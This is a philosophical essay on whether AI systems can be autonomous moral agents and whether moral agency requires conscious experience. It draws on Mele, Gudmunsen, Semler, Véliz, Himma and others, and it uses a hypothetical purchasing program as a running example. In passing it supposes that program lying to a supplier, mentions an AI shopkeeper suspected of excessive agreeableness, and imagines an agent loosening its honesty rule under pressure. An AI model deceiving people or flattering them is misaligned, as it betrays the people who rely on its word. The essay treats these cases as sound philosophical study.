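| A rival really has offered half the price | Yes, because the statement is now true | Tell the supplier |
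| The owner asks the program not to reveal the most she would pay | Yes, because keeping a secret is not the same as lying | Negotiate without revealing it |
| The owner calls the same lie "a standard negotiating tactic" | No | Decline as before |
| A man who has threatened the owner asks whether she is alone in the shop | Yes, because an honest answer could endanger her | Take the danger into account |

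If the program declined every instruction that mentioned a rival, it would fail the first test, and we would conclude that certain words triggered the refusal. If it agreed to tell the lie once the owner called it something else, it would fail the third. A program that passed many such tests, including ones its developer hadn't thought of, would respond to reasons in much the same sense as the cook does.

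Fischer and Ravizza add the requirement of ownership because hypnosis or subliminal advertising could in principle produce a process that responds to reasons. Gudmunsen makes the same point with an imaginary *Moral Decision Machine*. Its designers give it records of human moral decisions covering almost any circumstance. When the machine has to act, it finds a record that matches its situation in the relevant respects and does what the person in the record did. In a hostage negotiation, it might copy a patient negotiator, then switch to the record of someone who stormed the building if the hostage-taker refused to surrender.

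Gudmunsen argues that this machine responds to moral reasons about as well as people do, even if its style changes abruptly. It takes account of the hostages' welfare because the people it copies did. But it doesn't govern itself, because it takes all its moral decisions from other people. If this is right, a program could pass every test in the table and still not be autonomous.

### Values that nobody implanted

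Alfred Mele tries to say what ownership requires. In his best-known case, Ann is a philosopher who works very hard and enjoys it. Her colleague Beth works less because she values many other things. Their dean can't persuade Beth to change, so he hires scientists who secretly replace her values with copies of Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann. She is surprised by her new values but fully endorses them.

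Suppose nothing in Beth's present psychology distinguishes her from Ann, so she reflects on her desires and responds to reasons just as well. Many people still feel that Ann governs herself and Beth doesn't. Mele concludes that autonomy depends partly on a person's history. Someone can fail to be autonomous because others implanted her values in a way that bypassed her judgement. If the dean had changed Beth's mind by argument, he would not have bypassed hers. Frankfurt would have to accept that the altered Beth is as responsible as Ann, which Gudmunsen and many others find hard to believe.

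A machine meets Mele's condition only if nobody has overridden its values in this way. Whether the purchasing program meets it depends on when the program came to value honesty. If training made it honest before it had any other values, there was nothing to override. But suppose the program had worked for months to close deals by any means, and its developer then retrained it overnight to value honesty. If we can speak of its values at all, this looks more like what happened to Beth. The new value is better than the old one, but Mele's condition concerns only how an agent gets its values.

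Mele also describes a goddess, Diana, who plans a person's values from the start. Knowing how the universe will unfold, she assembles a human zygote so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will think carefully thirty years later and decide to do what she wants. Diana doesn't override any values, since Ernie had none before. Mele suggests that compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible, because in a deterministic universe his origin doesn't differ significantly from anyone else's. By the same reasoning, a machine could be autonomous even though somebody designed it.

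### Training, upbringing and manipulation

Many philosophers defend the idea that machines can be autonomous by comparing design with upbringing. Children don't choose their first values, and neither do programs. Parents praise and scold children, somewhat as developers reward some outputs and not others, and neither parents nor developers can ask for consent from a being not yet able to give it. Behdadi and Munthe report the argument that any condition excluding machines because somebody designed them would exclude humans too.

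Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä think that engineering a robot's character is closer to manipulation. One of Derk Pereboom's cases supports them. Neuroscientists program a man called Plum at the start of his life so that he often reasons selfishly, which later leads him to decide to kill White. We would probably excuse Plum if the neuroscientists had altered his reasoning a few seconds before the murder. Pereboom asks why it should matter that they did it decades earlier. Fischer answers that Plum's way of reasoning can still be his own even though other people gave it to him. He thinks Plum is responsible if they programmed him at the start of his life, but not if they interfered with him as an adult.

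Training a language model has something in common with each of these:

| | Ordinary upbringing | What the scientists did to Beth | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values beforehand | None at first | A full set, which the scientists replaced | None at first, but later training may replace earlier tendencies |
| Control over the result | Loose | Nearly complete | Close for traits that developers test, looser for others |
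| Other influences | Genes, friends, chance | Almost none on the new values | Text by a great many authors, and chance |
| Chance to reject the values later | Usually some | Little, since she now endorses them | Disputed |

Gudmunsen tries to make the difference between these cases exact with a notion from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. The *causal source* of an action is the earlier cause that is most reliably connected with it when circumstances vary. If you decide to go home, your decision is normally the causal source of your going. You would still have gone if it had rained, but not if you had decided to stay. But if a kidnapper was going to take you home whatever you decided, the kidnapper's plan was the causal source. Gudmunsen proposes that an agent isn't autonomous in an action if the action's causal source is something another agent did.

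By this criterion most people are autonomous in most of what they do. Parents influence their children, but the children's own decisions, evolved drives and chance usually matter more. A cult that indoctrinated a child from birth might be an exception. Developers have more control over a program than ordinary parents have over a child. They can run it thousands of times, see how often it agrees to deceive someone, and retrain it until it declines. The program would still have refused if the shop owner had phrased her instruction in many other ways, but different training would have changed its response. The training is therefore the causal source of the refusal, so the program isn't autonomous in refusing.

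One difficulty is that developers often produce traits they didn't want, such as the excessive readiness to agree that Anthropic suspected in its shopkeeper. Gudmunsen holds that manipulation doesn't have to be intentional, so unwanted traits can undermine autonomy too. But if nobody can predict how a change in training would affect a trait, the training is less reliably connected to it. By this criterion, the program would then be more autonomous in its unplanned quirks than in its carefully trained principles. We would expect the reverse of a person, who governs herself by her considered principles.

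Limiting the criterion to changes caused by agents also creates a problem. Mele imagines that Beth passes through an electrical field that happens to change her exactly as the scientists would have. No agent caused the change, so Gudmunsen accepts that this Beth is autonomous. Yet she lost her old values just as suddenly and had just as little say in it. Frankfurt and Gary Watson argue that natural causes and other people's plans can't differ in how much freedom they leave us. If they are right, the dean's involvement may affect our judgement mainly because it gives us someone else to blame. The criterion would then help us assign responsibility for what Beth does, but not determine whether she governs herself.

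### Assessments of current systems

Formosa and colleagues conclude that current AI systems are not autonomous and lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, which continually adjusts its movements to stay alive. Their reasons are that people specify the systems' objectives in advance, and that language models depend on a fixed set of training data, don't learn from what happens to them, and have no body through which to engage with an environment.

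Formosa and colleagues think full autonomy requires much more. An autonomous agent's values must be authentically its own, and it needs certain skills and attitudes, such as critical reflection and self-respect. It must also have worthwhile options. They cite the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He has a choice, but he hardly directs his own life. They think a language model lacks all of this. It can write "I respect myself", but without self-understanding it can't develop self-respect. They liken current systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because others have imposed the systems' values through training, data and feedback, and the systems can't critically revise them.

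The claims about basic agency fit a thermostat better than a language-model agent. Users give such an agent new goals all the time, and it sets many of the intermediate goals itself. It can change its next step based on what it finds during a task, even if the underlying model stays the same, although the agents in *When Successful Strategies Fail* did this unreliably. The bacterium didn't choose its own objective either, and an agent may not need to maintain itself as a bacterium does.

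The comparison with oppression is more persuasive, but autonomy depends on whether a system can revise its values, not on whether they were imposed. Some people who grow up under oppression come to question what they learned, so the imposed values didn't permanently prevent them from governing themselves. A woman who rejects what her family taught her may live differently for the rest of her life. A language model can already write a good criticism of a principle it was trained on, but the model is the same after the conversation ends, and it will apply the principle to the next user unless somebody retrains it.

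An agent that kept notes between tasks could come closer to this. Suppose the purchasing program concluded that its rule against deception was too strict, recorded its reasons, and followed a revised rule from then on. We would still have to ask whether it had revised the rule for good reasons or because the owner had kept pressuring it. Formosa and colleagues based their assessment partly on what systems could do at the time, so a system that revised its principles for good reasons would weaken that assessment.

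Formosa and colleagues don't rule out a limited form of moral agency in future machines. They give the example of a toaster whose warning light turns on when the toaster is too hot to touch. The designer was thinking about the user's safety, but the toaster didn't reason about anything. If it turned on its light because it had concluded that it ought to warn people, it would be an *explicit ethical agent*, a term from the philosopher James Moor. Formosa and colleagues would consider a machine a limited moral agent only if it could reason this way about a wide range of new cases. They think the most promising design would combine explicit moral principles with learning from examples, but they admit that what looks like moral deliberation in such a machine might be only sophisticated pattern matching.

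Gudmunsen holds that no existing artificial system is autonomous, including those that learn from data, because the causal source of what each one does is its design. On his account, a much more capable model wouldn't be autonomous either if its developers had trained it in the same way.

Gudmunsen's further reason concerns *moral deference*, or relying entirely on someone else's word about right and wrong. In an example by the philosopher Alison Hills, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many philosophers feel that there is a problem with this even if the friend is right. Hills argues that Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong, so she might fail to see that the same applies to chicken. Gudmunsen relies instead on the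 explanation that the belief doesn't express Eleanor's own character, so she isn't governing herself when she acts on it.

He thinks many artificial systems defer in this way. A system that learns from human feedback treats its supervisors' approval as the standard for what is right. He considers language models, which learn from what people have written, a borderline case. The purchasing program would be deferring if it refused only because people had approved of similar refusals during training.

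The best reply is that an agent can learn a principle from others without deferring to them forever. Eleanor might at first believe that eating meat is wrong because her friend says so, then read about how farms treat animals, and a year later believe it because of what she has read. Her belief would no longer depend on her friend's word. We could ask whether the purchasing program can explain what is wrong with deceiving the supplier, apply that explanation to cases its training didn't cover, and disagree with its trainers when the explanation implies they are wrong. If it can, that would be evidence that it doesn't merely defer, though weaker evidence than in Eleanor's case, because training may also have taught the program which explanations people like to hear.

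Gudmunsen would still say that the program's training is the causal source of its refusal. He proposes letting artificial agents evolve in a simulated environment, so that evolution, not a designer, would be the causal source of their actions. He acknowledges that designers would have to interfere very little, since their choices about the environment could again undermine the agents' autonomy. Even if they succeeded, an evolved program that lied to suppliers because lying had helped its ancestors survive would not obviously govern itself better than a trained program that had examined its reasons for being honest and kept to them.

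## Whether moral autonomy needs phenomenal states

Suppose the purchasing program felt nothing, yet did everything we would expect of a self-governing buyer, including explaining why it is wrong to lie to the supplier and applying that explanation to new cases. Some philosophers would say it governed itself and deserved credit for its honesty. Others would say it only imitated an honest buyer, because a being that feels nothing can't have moral reasons.

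Both sides agree that a moral agent must be able to use what it knows. If the program had stored a warning that a cleaning product was toxic but couldn't draw on it when placing orders, we could hardly expect it to consider the danger. Philosophers call information *access conscious* when a system can use it in memory, reasoning and action. A person's functional duplicate has access consciousness by definition. Neil Levy thinks access consciousness is the only kind that matters for moral responsibility. Madva (2019) argues against him in *Equal Rights for Zombies?* that phenomenal consciousness matters too.

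The dispute is about whether a moral agent must be capable of conscious experience, not whether it must be conscious of each act. Drivers often brake without noticing, and they are still responsible for how they drive. Semler makes the much stronger claim that a being that was never conscious of anything could be a moral agent.

### Semler's argument

Semler's argument has five steps:

1. A moral agent is a being that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does.
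2. To do this, it needs to be able to act intentionally, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them.
3. A being without phenomenal states could have each of these capacities to the degree that moral agency requires.
4. Moral agency requires nothing else, such as motivation, that depends on phenomenal states.
5. So a being without phenomenal states could be a moral agent.

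Semler grants that a being without experience would understand pain less fully than we do, but holds that it could still understand pain "to the degree that moral agency requires." Nobody understands any concept completely, and people with little imagination still have moral obligations. Her opponents therefore have to show that moral agency requires the understanding that such a being would lack.

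Semler also draws a more modest conclusion, that even if she has not proved experience unnecessary, anyone who thinks it is necessary should now say which capacity depends on it and why.

Semler's argument in *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) is about possible machines. She argues that existing AI systems lack the mental states that intentional action requires and have very little moral competence. On her view, neither deficit is a lack of feelings.

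### Beliefs and intentions without experience

Semler's case for intentional action relies on the leading theories of belief, none of which refers to feeling. Some philosophers reject those theories because they think experience is what makes a mental state *about* something. John Searle held that a being that could never be conscious couldn't have intentional states, and that an unconscious belief is a belief only because it could become conscious. Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel hold that conscious states are about things in their own right, while unconscious states are about things only through their connections to conscious ones.

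One of Searle's arguments concerns a person who wants a glass of water. Water is H₂O, so whenever her desire leads her to water, it also leads her to H₂O. Searle thought that facts about her behaviour couldn't show that she wants it *as water* and not *as H₂O*, though the difference is obvious from her own point of view. He concluded that what a desire is about, in this fine-grained sense, depends on how things seem to the person who has it.

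Functionalists, who identify mental states by their causes and effects, can reply that a fuller description of her behaviour shows the difference. If she knows no chemistry, she will reach for the bottle labelled "water" and ignore the one labelled "H₂O". Her functional duplicate would do the same. Searle's defenders may ask what makes the word "water" mean water to her, and functionalists will then have to describe more of what she is disposed to say and do. Perhaps no such description will completely specify her desire, but it isn't clear that a feeling would help, since the experience of thinking about water might be just like the experience of thinking about some other clear, tasteless liquid.

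The phenomenal account explains why Semler's examples can't refute it. A sleeping accountant still believes that her tax return is due in January, and according to Horgan and Kriegel, she does so because the belief is suitably connected to her conscious life. An unfelt belief about Switzerland is therefore compatible with their account, as long as the person who holds it feels other things.

The phenomenal account has difficulty with the accountant's duplicate, who has no conscious life for her states to be connected to. She files her return on time, worries aloud about penalties and corrects a colleague who gets the date wrong. The account implies that she believes nothing about the deadline, even though supposing that she does would explain and predict her behavior as well as it does the original's. Functionalists take this as a sign that the account no longer describes what we ordinarily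 mean by belief, since we ascribe beliefs to one another largely to explain such behavior. Defenders of the account can answer that a useful supposition may still be false. If they are right, no machine without experience could act intentionally, and Semler's argument fails. But people can hold that moral agents need experience without accepting such a demanding theory of belief, and most of their arguments concern morality in particular.

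### Understanding why an act is wrong

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines can't make moral judgements because no set of rules captures morality. For example, the rule that we should keep promises has exceptions, and any list of them will leave some out. They also suggested that moral judgement has a phenomenal quality. In later work with Brian Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argued that robots can't act for reasons because they are not conscious.

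Semler points out that the complaint about rules is separate from the complaint about experience. If morality doesn't fit into rules, machines that follow a moral rulebook have a problem whether or not they feel anything. A being without experience could deliberate as flexibly as we do. Language models also make the complaint about rules less pressing than it was in 2015, because they learned from a great many examples of human writing and nobody wrote down how they should answer each moral question.

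Sparrow (2021) raises a different worry in *Why machines cannot be moral*. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. When a widow tells a friend to forgive his dying father, she can speak with an authority that a teenager using the same words would lack. A program that had read every book about grief would be more like the teenager. This is a good reason to doubt a program's authority as an adviser, but it concerns the program's lack of a life as much as its lack of feelings. A functional duplicate of the widow would have buried a husband and rearranged her days around his absence. The two sides disagree about whether she would thereby have lived through a loss.

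*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) makes the argument that depends most directly on experience. A moral zombie is a being that acts as we do in moral matters, such as by giving to charity or sometimes betraying its friends, but feels no pain, pleasure, empathy or guilt. Véliz finds it easy to imagine such a being affecting the world, as a hurricane does, but finds the idea of it as a moral agent incoherent. She thinks existing algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of what they do, since they already affect who gets a job and who goes to jail.

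Véliz argues mainly that you have to know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone. She imagines a robot that offers to carry a man's heavy shopping. A person might offer because she knows how much arms can ache. The robot doesn't know what that feels like, so in Véliz's view the man's struggle is only an instruction that its programming converts into an offer of help, not a reason for it to help.

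Semler replies by distinguishing knowledge of how pain feels from everything else we know about it, such as that people in pain want it to stop, that it distracts and exhausts them, and that it is wrong to cause it without good reason. We use this second kind of knowledge whenever we think about someone else's pain, because we don't feel that pain ourselves. A being that had only this second kind could work out that the man needs help and that his need is a reason to help him. Similarly, you can know what sandpaper is without having touched it, if you know that it is rough and what people use it for.

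Raffaele Rodogno has argued that someone who never felt moral emotions would not fully grasp the concept of wrongness. He compares this person to a blind woman with a device that tells her the colour of everything she touches. She can apply colour words correctly, but Rodogno thinks she doesn't fully grasp why people find some colours calming and others exciting, because these effects depend on what the colours look like. Semler answers that she could learn which colours calm people and even why, for instance by studying the brain. It would be odd to say that she lacked the concept of red merely because some of her conclusions took more work.

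Understanding requires more than having concepts. Semler uses Alison Hills's list of abilities, which we can apply to the lie about the rival's price. Someone who understands why the lie is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words and see that the act is wrong once she knows the reasons. She can also do this in similar cases, such as a lie about a delivery date. None of these abilities is described in terms of feelings, and the purchasing program we imagined at the start has all of them.

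Véliz thinks that some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, extended by imagination, is enough for us to understand harms we haven't experienced. Semler doubts that such limited experience contributes as much to that understanding as it seems to. A woman who has only ever been a little sad can't work out what severe depression is like, and a depressed friend might resent her for trying. Many people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though none of us can imagine what its suffering is like.

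All these examples involve people who feel something, as Semler admits. She asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why knowing how it feels would help with the rest of morality. The first request is easier to meet than the second. The explanation of why it is bad to burn somebody ends with the fact that it hurts. A being that had never felt anything could repeat this explanation but might not see why it settles the matter, like someone who can tell that a joke is funny only from other people's laughter. But many wrongs don't depend on how anything feels. Cheating in an exam is unfair even if nobody suffers, and a being without experience could understand that as well as we do. If Véliz is right about pain, such a being would have a serious gap in its moral understanding, but it could still be a moral agent in other matters, much as a person who is insensitive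 to one kind of harm can be responsible for causing others.

### Caring enough to act

A person could understand that she ought to help without being moved to do it. Véliz argues that reasons move us because things matter to us, and that nothing matters to a being that feels nothing. An algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, each with a number for its importance. In her view, a being that can't feel can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons.

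Véliz illustrates this with the algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States. They look for people in the poorest areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. An employee with this job might come to think it shameful and quit, but the algorithm can't assess the purpose it serves. She adds that you can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons; you can only reprogram it.

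This was a fair description of advertising software in 2021. It is less clearly true of language-model agents, which people instruct in ordinary language. If the shop owner tells the purchasing program that one supplier's paper comes from illegally cleared forests, it may recommend another supplier without anyone reprogramming it. Véliz could say that the owner's words are just another input, but so are the words one person uses to persuade another. To defend the contrast, Véliz has to rely on the claim that the forests matter to the person and not to the program.

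Semler replies that feeling can't be the only source of moral motivation unless people act only for the sake of their own feelings, a theory most philosophers reject. Kant described a man so overwhelmed by sorrow that other people's troubles no longer touch him, but who still makes himself help someone because it is his duty. Kant thought this action had moral worth. Likewise, a being without experience could want others to do well and act on that desire. Semler suggests it might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

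Kant's example only partly supports her. It shows that sympathy isn't necessary, but not that a person with no feelings at all could be moved to act. The man in the example is in deep sorrow, so he feels a great deal, and Kant also thought that people feel respect for the moral law.

Elisa Aaltola draws on research on psychopathy, which finds that psychopaths are good at representing what others feel but poor at sharing those feelings. She reports the reverse pattern in autistic people. Since autistic people are moral agents and psychopaths seem not to be, she concludes that moral agency requires sharing feelings. Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may be moral agents who understand what is wrong and do it anyway, or they may fail to be moral agents because of other problems, such as difficulty controlling themselves. Comparing the two groups isn't enough to tell which explanation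 is correct, because they differ in more than one respect.

Suppose a father sits up all night with a sick child, and his functional duplicate does the same. The duplicate checks the child's temperature every half hour, can't concentrate on anything else and stops whatever he is doing when she coughs. If feelings *cause* the father to stay, then whatever does the same job in the duplicate causes him to stay too. So Véliz has to say that the duplicate is moved, but not in the right way, because his concern for the child isn't felt.

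If the child found out that her father wasn't conscious, she might feel that he had never loved her, which would be a terrible discovery. But it doesn't follow that he had no reason to look after her or that he deserved no credit for doing so. She would lose a relationship, and Semler's thesis allows for this loss. Semler holds that non-conscious moral agents would be unable to fill certain roles in the moral community.

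The causal claim still matters for real machines. In people, feelings help direct attention and overcome laziness, so a machine without them would need something else to do both. Ronald Arkin has argued that robots in war might behave better than soldiers because they don't get frightened or angry. He may be right, but the absence of fear gives a robot no reason to spare anyone, so its designers would have to supply one.

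### Praise and blame

Himma accepts a conventional account of moral agency, in which the agent has to choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which principles are relevant and applying them correctly in clear cases, such as recognising that setting fire to someone is murder. Himma admits that this account doesn't mention consciousness, but he thinks the account presupposes it, because moral agents are accountable for what they do and it makes no sense to hold something accountable if it isn't conscious. He argues that praise and punishment are rational only when we direct them at beings that can feel states such as pride and shame.

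Part of this is convincing. It would be pointless to throw a party for a robot to make it happy if it couldn't be happy. But blame has several functions, and not all of them depend on how the wrongdoer feels. Suppose the purchasing program did lie to the supplier:

| What the supplier might want from blaming it | Does the program have to feel anything? |
|---|---|
| To make it suffer for what it did | Yes |
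| To make it feel what the lie was like for him | Yes |
| To get an explanation | No |
| To get an apology and compensation | No, unless an apology must express felt regret |
| To stop it from lying again | No |
| To make it clear to others that the lie was wrong | No |

Himma could reply that the items which don't need feelings aren't really blame, since we also ask why a bridge collapsed, repair it and warn people about it. But we don't ask the bridge to explain itself. If the program could explain why it lied, recognise that its reasons were bad and act differently as a result, the supplier would be dealing with it much as he deals with a dishonest salesman. Semler makes the same point about a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that it did wrong, can say why and offers to compensate the victim. She sees no reason why its lack of shared feeling should excuse it.

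We also blame people who will never feel anything as a result. Historians condemn emperors who died two thousand years ago, and a woman may blame a former friend without telling her. Himma can accept this, because the emperors and the friend were capable of shame when they acted. Blame therefore need not aim to produce shame, but these cases don't show that it would be appropriate to blame a being that had never been capable of shame.

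Madva defends a requirement of experience on similar grounds. He draws on P. F. Strawson, who explained moral responsibility through our emotional responses to one another, such as resentment and gratitude. When you resent someone for betraying you, you want them to recognise what they did to you, and many people think that recognition has to be felt. Semler acknowledges that theories of responsibility centred on emotions may exclude non-conscious agents.

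These theories need not exclude such agents from responsibility altogether. David Shoemaker distinguishes being *answerable* for an action, where others can properly ask for one's reasons, from being *accountable* for it, where one is a proper target of anger or gratitude. A being without experience might be answerable but not accountable. Whether we then call it a moral agent depends on how much responsibility we take that term to require. Semler's thesis similarly distinguishes agents whose acts can be wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them.

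Himma's argument is strongest on punishment. If people who do wrong deserve to suffer, a being that can't suffer can't get what it deserves, which was Sparrow's point about autonomous weapons. Tollon accepts that his own account offers little help to people who want somebody to punish. But he denies that an agent has to be punishable to be responsible, and some human cases support him. For example, a murderer who dies before anyone finds the victim's body is never punished but is no less responsible.

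### Tollon's argument from other minds

Tollon tries to avoid the question of what experience contributes. His target is Johnson's condition that a moral agent must have internal mental states, including an intention to act. He complains that she never says why only acts with such causes count as moral actions, and simply takes human beings as the model. He then argues roughly as follows:

1. We can't observe mental states in other people, and have to infer them from behaviour.
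2. So we can't verify that anyone else has the mental states that moral agency is supposed to require.
3. If moral agency required verified mental states, we couldn't count other people as moral agents.
4. Any acceptable theory must count most adults as moral agents.
5. So moral agency can't require such states, and we should define it by what we can observe.

For the last step, Tollon uses Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction and, like them, considers only what we could see in a 30-second video of the agent. At that level, a person and a machine might both meet Floridi and Sanders's three criteria for agency. Tollon returns to the argument in *Do others mind?* (2021) and concludes that we may one day face situations for which a machine is responsible and no human is.

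Johnson says that a moral agent must *have* certain mental states, not that anyone must be able to verify them. A condition can be correct even if it is hard to check, as the sincerity of a witness is. If we can't be certain who has these states, that only means we can't be certain who is a moral agent. Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, defends the corresponding view of experience. He imagines a robot gardener that shows every sign of distress when its owner mistreats it. He thinks there is a correct answer to whether the robot is really in distress, even if nobody could ever be sure of it, and that a whole society could get it wrong.

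Tollon could restate his argument as a practical one, that a condition nobody could ever apply would be useless for deciding whom to hold responsible. But we do apply the condition to one another, without being certain that it is met. Other people have bodies and brains like ours and learned to talk about pain in the same way, so we have good reason to think they feel it too. Véliz argues that we lack comparable reasons for machines. She can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she can't prove it of rocks either, and she thinks the burden of proof is on those who say that algorithms feel. Language models now resemble us in more ways than the algorithms she had in mind. But they learned to write about feelings from people who had them, so what they write is weaker evidence of feeling than the same words from a person.

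Another problem is that Tollon applies the argument to all internal mental states, so it would make intentions irrelevant as well as feelings, a conclusion most people wouldn't want. A 30-second video of a nurse giving a fatal injection wouldn't show whether she had mixed up two bottles or planned a murder. We can't observe her intention directly, but we don't conclude that it's irrelevant. Investigators ask who labelled the bottles, what she had searched for online and whether she stood to inherit.

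Semler's position is easier to defend here. She still requires beliefs, desires and intentions, but argues that they need not be felt. If these are functional states, we can learn about them by observing an agent's behavior in varied circumstances and examining its internal workings. Neither method could distinguish a person from a functional duplicate who lacked experience. Moral agency would therefore be easier to detect if it did not require experience, which gives us a reason to hope that it doesn't, but not a reason to believe so.

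### Corporations as a test case

Corporations are a real example, unlike the imaginary beings discussed so far. Many people think corporations can be morally responsible although they have no experiences of their own. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this view in *Group Agency* (2011). They consider an agent fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options on the available evidence, and controls which option it takes. A well-organised company can meet all three conditions through its procedures.

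One objection is that the company's judgements are only its members' judgements under another name. List and Pettit answer with a puzzle about voting. Suppose a ferry company will repair a ship if it is unsafe and the company can afford the repairs, and that its three directors disagree:

| | Is the ship unsafe? | Can we afford the repairs? | Should we repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
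| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors voted separately in each column, the company would hold that the ship was unsafe and the repairs affordable, but that it shouldn't make them. To keep the company consistent, the directors might vote only on the first two questions and draw the conclusion from the results. The company would then repair the ship although two of its three directors think it shouldn't, so its judgement isn't simply that of most of its members.

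Sometimes there also seems to be nobody else to blame. In 1979, an Air New Zealand plane flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing everyone on board. The pilot didn't know that the autopilot's route had changed, and would almost certainly have avoided the mountain if he had. According to one account, airlines usually passed on such changes by word of mouth, and nobody in particular had the job of telling him. Investigators, according to the same account, concluded that neither the staff on duty nor the designers of this informal system could be held responsible. If anyone was responsible, perhaps it was the airline.

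If an airline can be responsible without feeling anything, moral agency might not require experience. Semler anticipates the critics' reply that a corporation is full of people who do feel things. The ferry company's directors can imagine passengers drowning and dread facing their families. After a disaster, they can be ashamed on the company's behalf. On this view, the people in the company supply whatever experience moral agency requires.

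We can test this reply by replacing the directors with functional duplicates that feel nothing. The duplicates would vote the same way, so the company would reach the same decisions by the same procedures. Someone who thinks responsibility doesn't require experience will say the company is still responsible, while a critic will say it no longer is, because nobody in it feels anything. Both are repeating their views about individuals. Corporations therefore give us some reason to think that a responsible agent need not have feelings *of its own*, provided that List and Pettit are right about them. But corporations can't show that there could be responsibility with no experience anywhere in the system, so Semler doesn't rest her argument on them.

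The crash also raises a difficulty for Himma's view that praise and blame make sense only for beings that can feel pride and shame. If he is right, blaming the airline must be either confused or an indirect way of blaming people. The investigators found no people to blame, so on his view the families' anger at the airline had no proper target. He could accept this, since anger sometimes has none. He could also say that the anger was a demand that the airline's staff reform it, which is more about the future than the past. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess suggest instead that a corporation can have something that works like guilt, if blame leads it to acknowledge a wrong, make amends and change its procedures. Himma would deny that this functional kind of remorse is enough for blame to make sense.

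### What people say about Acme

Experiments published in 2008 by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz suggest that most people treat corporations as having some mental states but not others. Participants read sentences about an imaginary Acme Corporation and rated each from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). They accepted sentences that described the company as deciding, wanting or intending something, but Scientific American reports that they were unwilling to say it was "experiencing great joy" or "getting depressed". Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people distinguish phenomenal states from other mental states, and ascribe only the non-phenomenal ones to groups.

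Participants rated a sentence about a company "experiencing a sudden urge" to pursue internet advertising higher than Knobe and Prinz had expected. In a follow-up, some participants read the same sentence and others read a version with "feeling" in place of "experiencing". The average rating was 2.9 for "experiencing" and 3.9 for "feeling", and 3.5 overall. Knobe and Prinz thought the original rating might have been high by chance, and the new ratings were indeed below the middle of the scale. But if participants were trying to avoid ascribing feelings to a company, it is strange that they preferred the version with "feeling".

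Knobe and Prinz also compared sentences that mentioned feeling with sentences that did not. For example, people were more willing to say that a company was upset than that it was feeling upset. A later comparison of this kind found no significant difference.

Sytsma and Machery object to the design because Acme differs from a person in much more than whether it has experiences. It has no face, doesn't cry and can't lie awake at night, so people may refuse to call it depressed because it doesn't do what depressed people do. To show that people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, they argue, researchers must rule out that participants are only responding to differences in behaviour and function. They recommend comparing beings described as behaving and functioning in the same way, in effect a person and her functional duplicate. Studies with stricter designs have not reproduced Knobe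 and Prinz's result.

The pattern may also vary between cultures. Michael Bruno, Bryce Huebner and Hagop Sarkissian also found it among participants in Hong Kong, but the difference between groups and individuals was smaller than among Americans.

Even a perfectly designed experiment of this kind wouldn't settle whether a moral agent needs experience, because a sentence can sound natural without being literally true. People say that a car doesn't want to start on cold mornings, but few of them think it has desires. When they say that Acme wants to change its image, they may mean only that its managers do. The ratings don't show whether people mean this or think that Acme itself has desires.

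The experiments also covered mental states, not responsibility. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner came closer to studying responsibility in a 2007 paper. They found that when people judge whether it would be wrong to harm a being, they are influenced mainly by whether they think it can feel. When people judge whether the being itself can do wrong, they rely more on whether they think it can plan and control itself. If most people think this way, the ordinary concept of a moral agent may be closer to Semler's than to Himma's.

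Survey evidence that people blame beings they think feel nothing would count against the claim that experience is obviously part of what "moral agent" means, but it wouldn't show that people are right to blame them. In medieval Europe, courts sometimes put pigs on trial for killing children, and a survey taken at the time might have found that people thought the pigs deserved punishment. Whether they did depends on what a pig can understand and what makes punishment fair, and a survey of opinion couldn't have settled either question.
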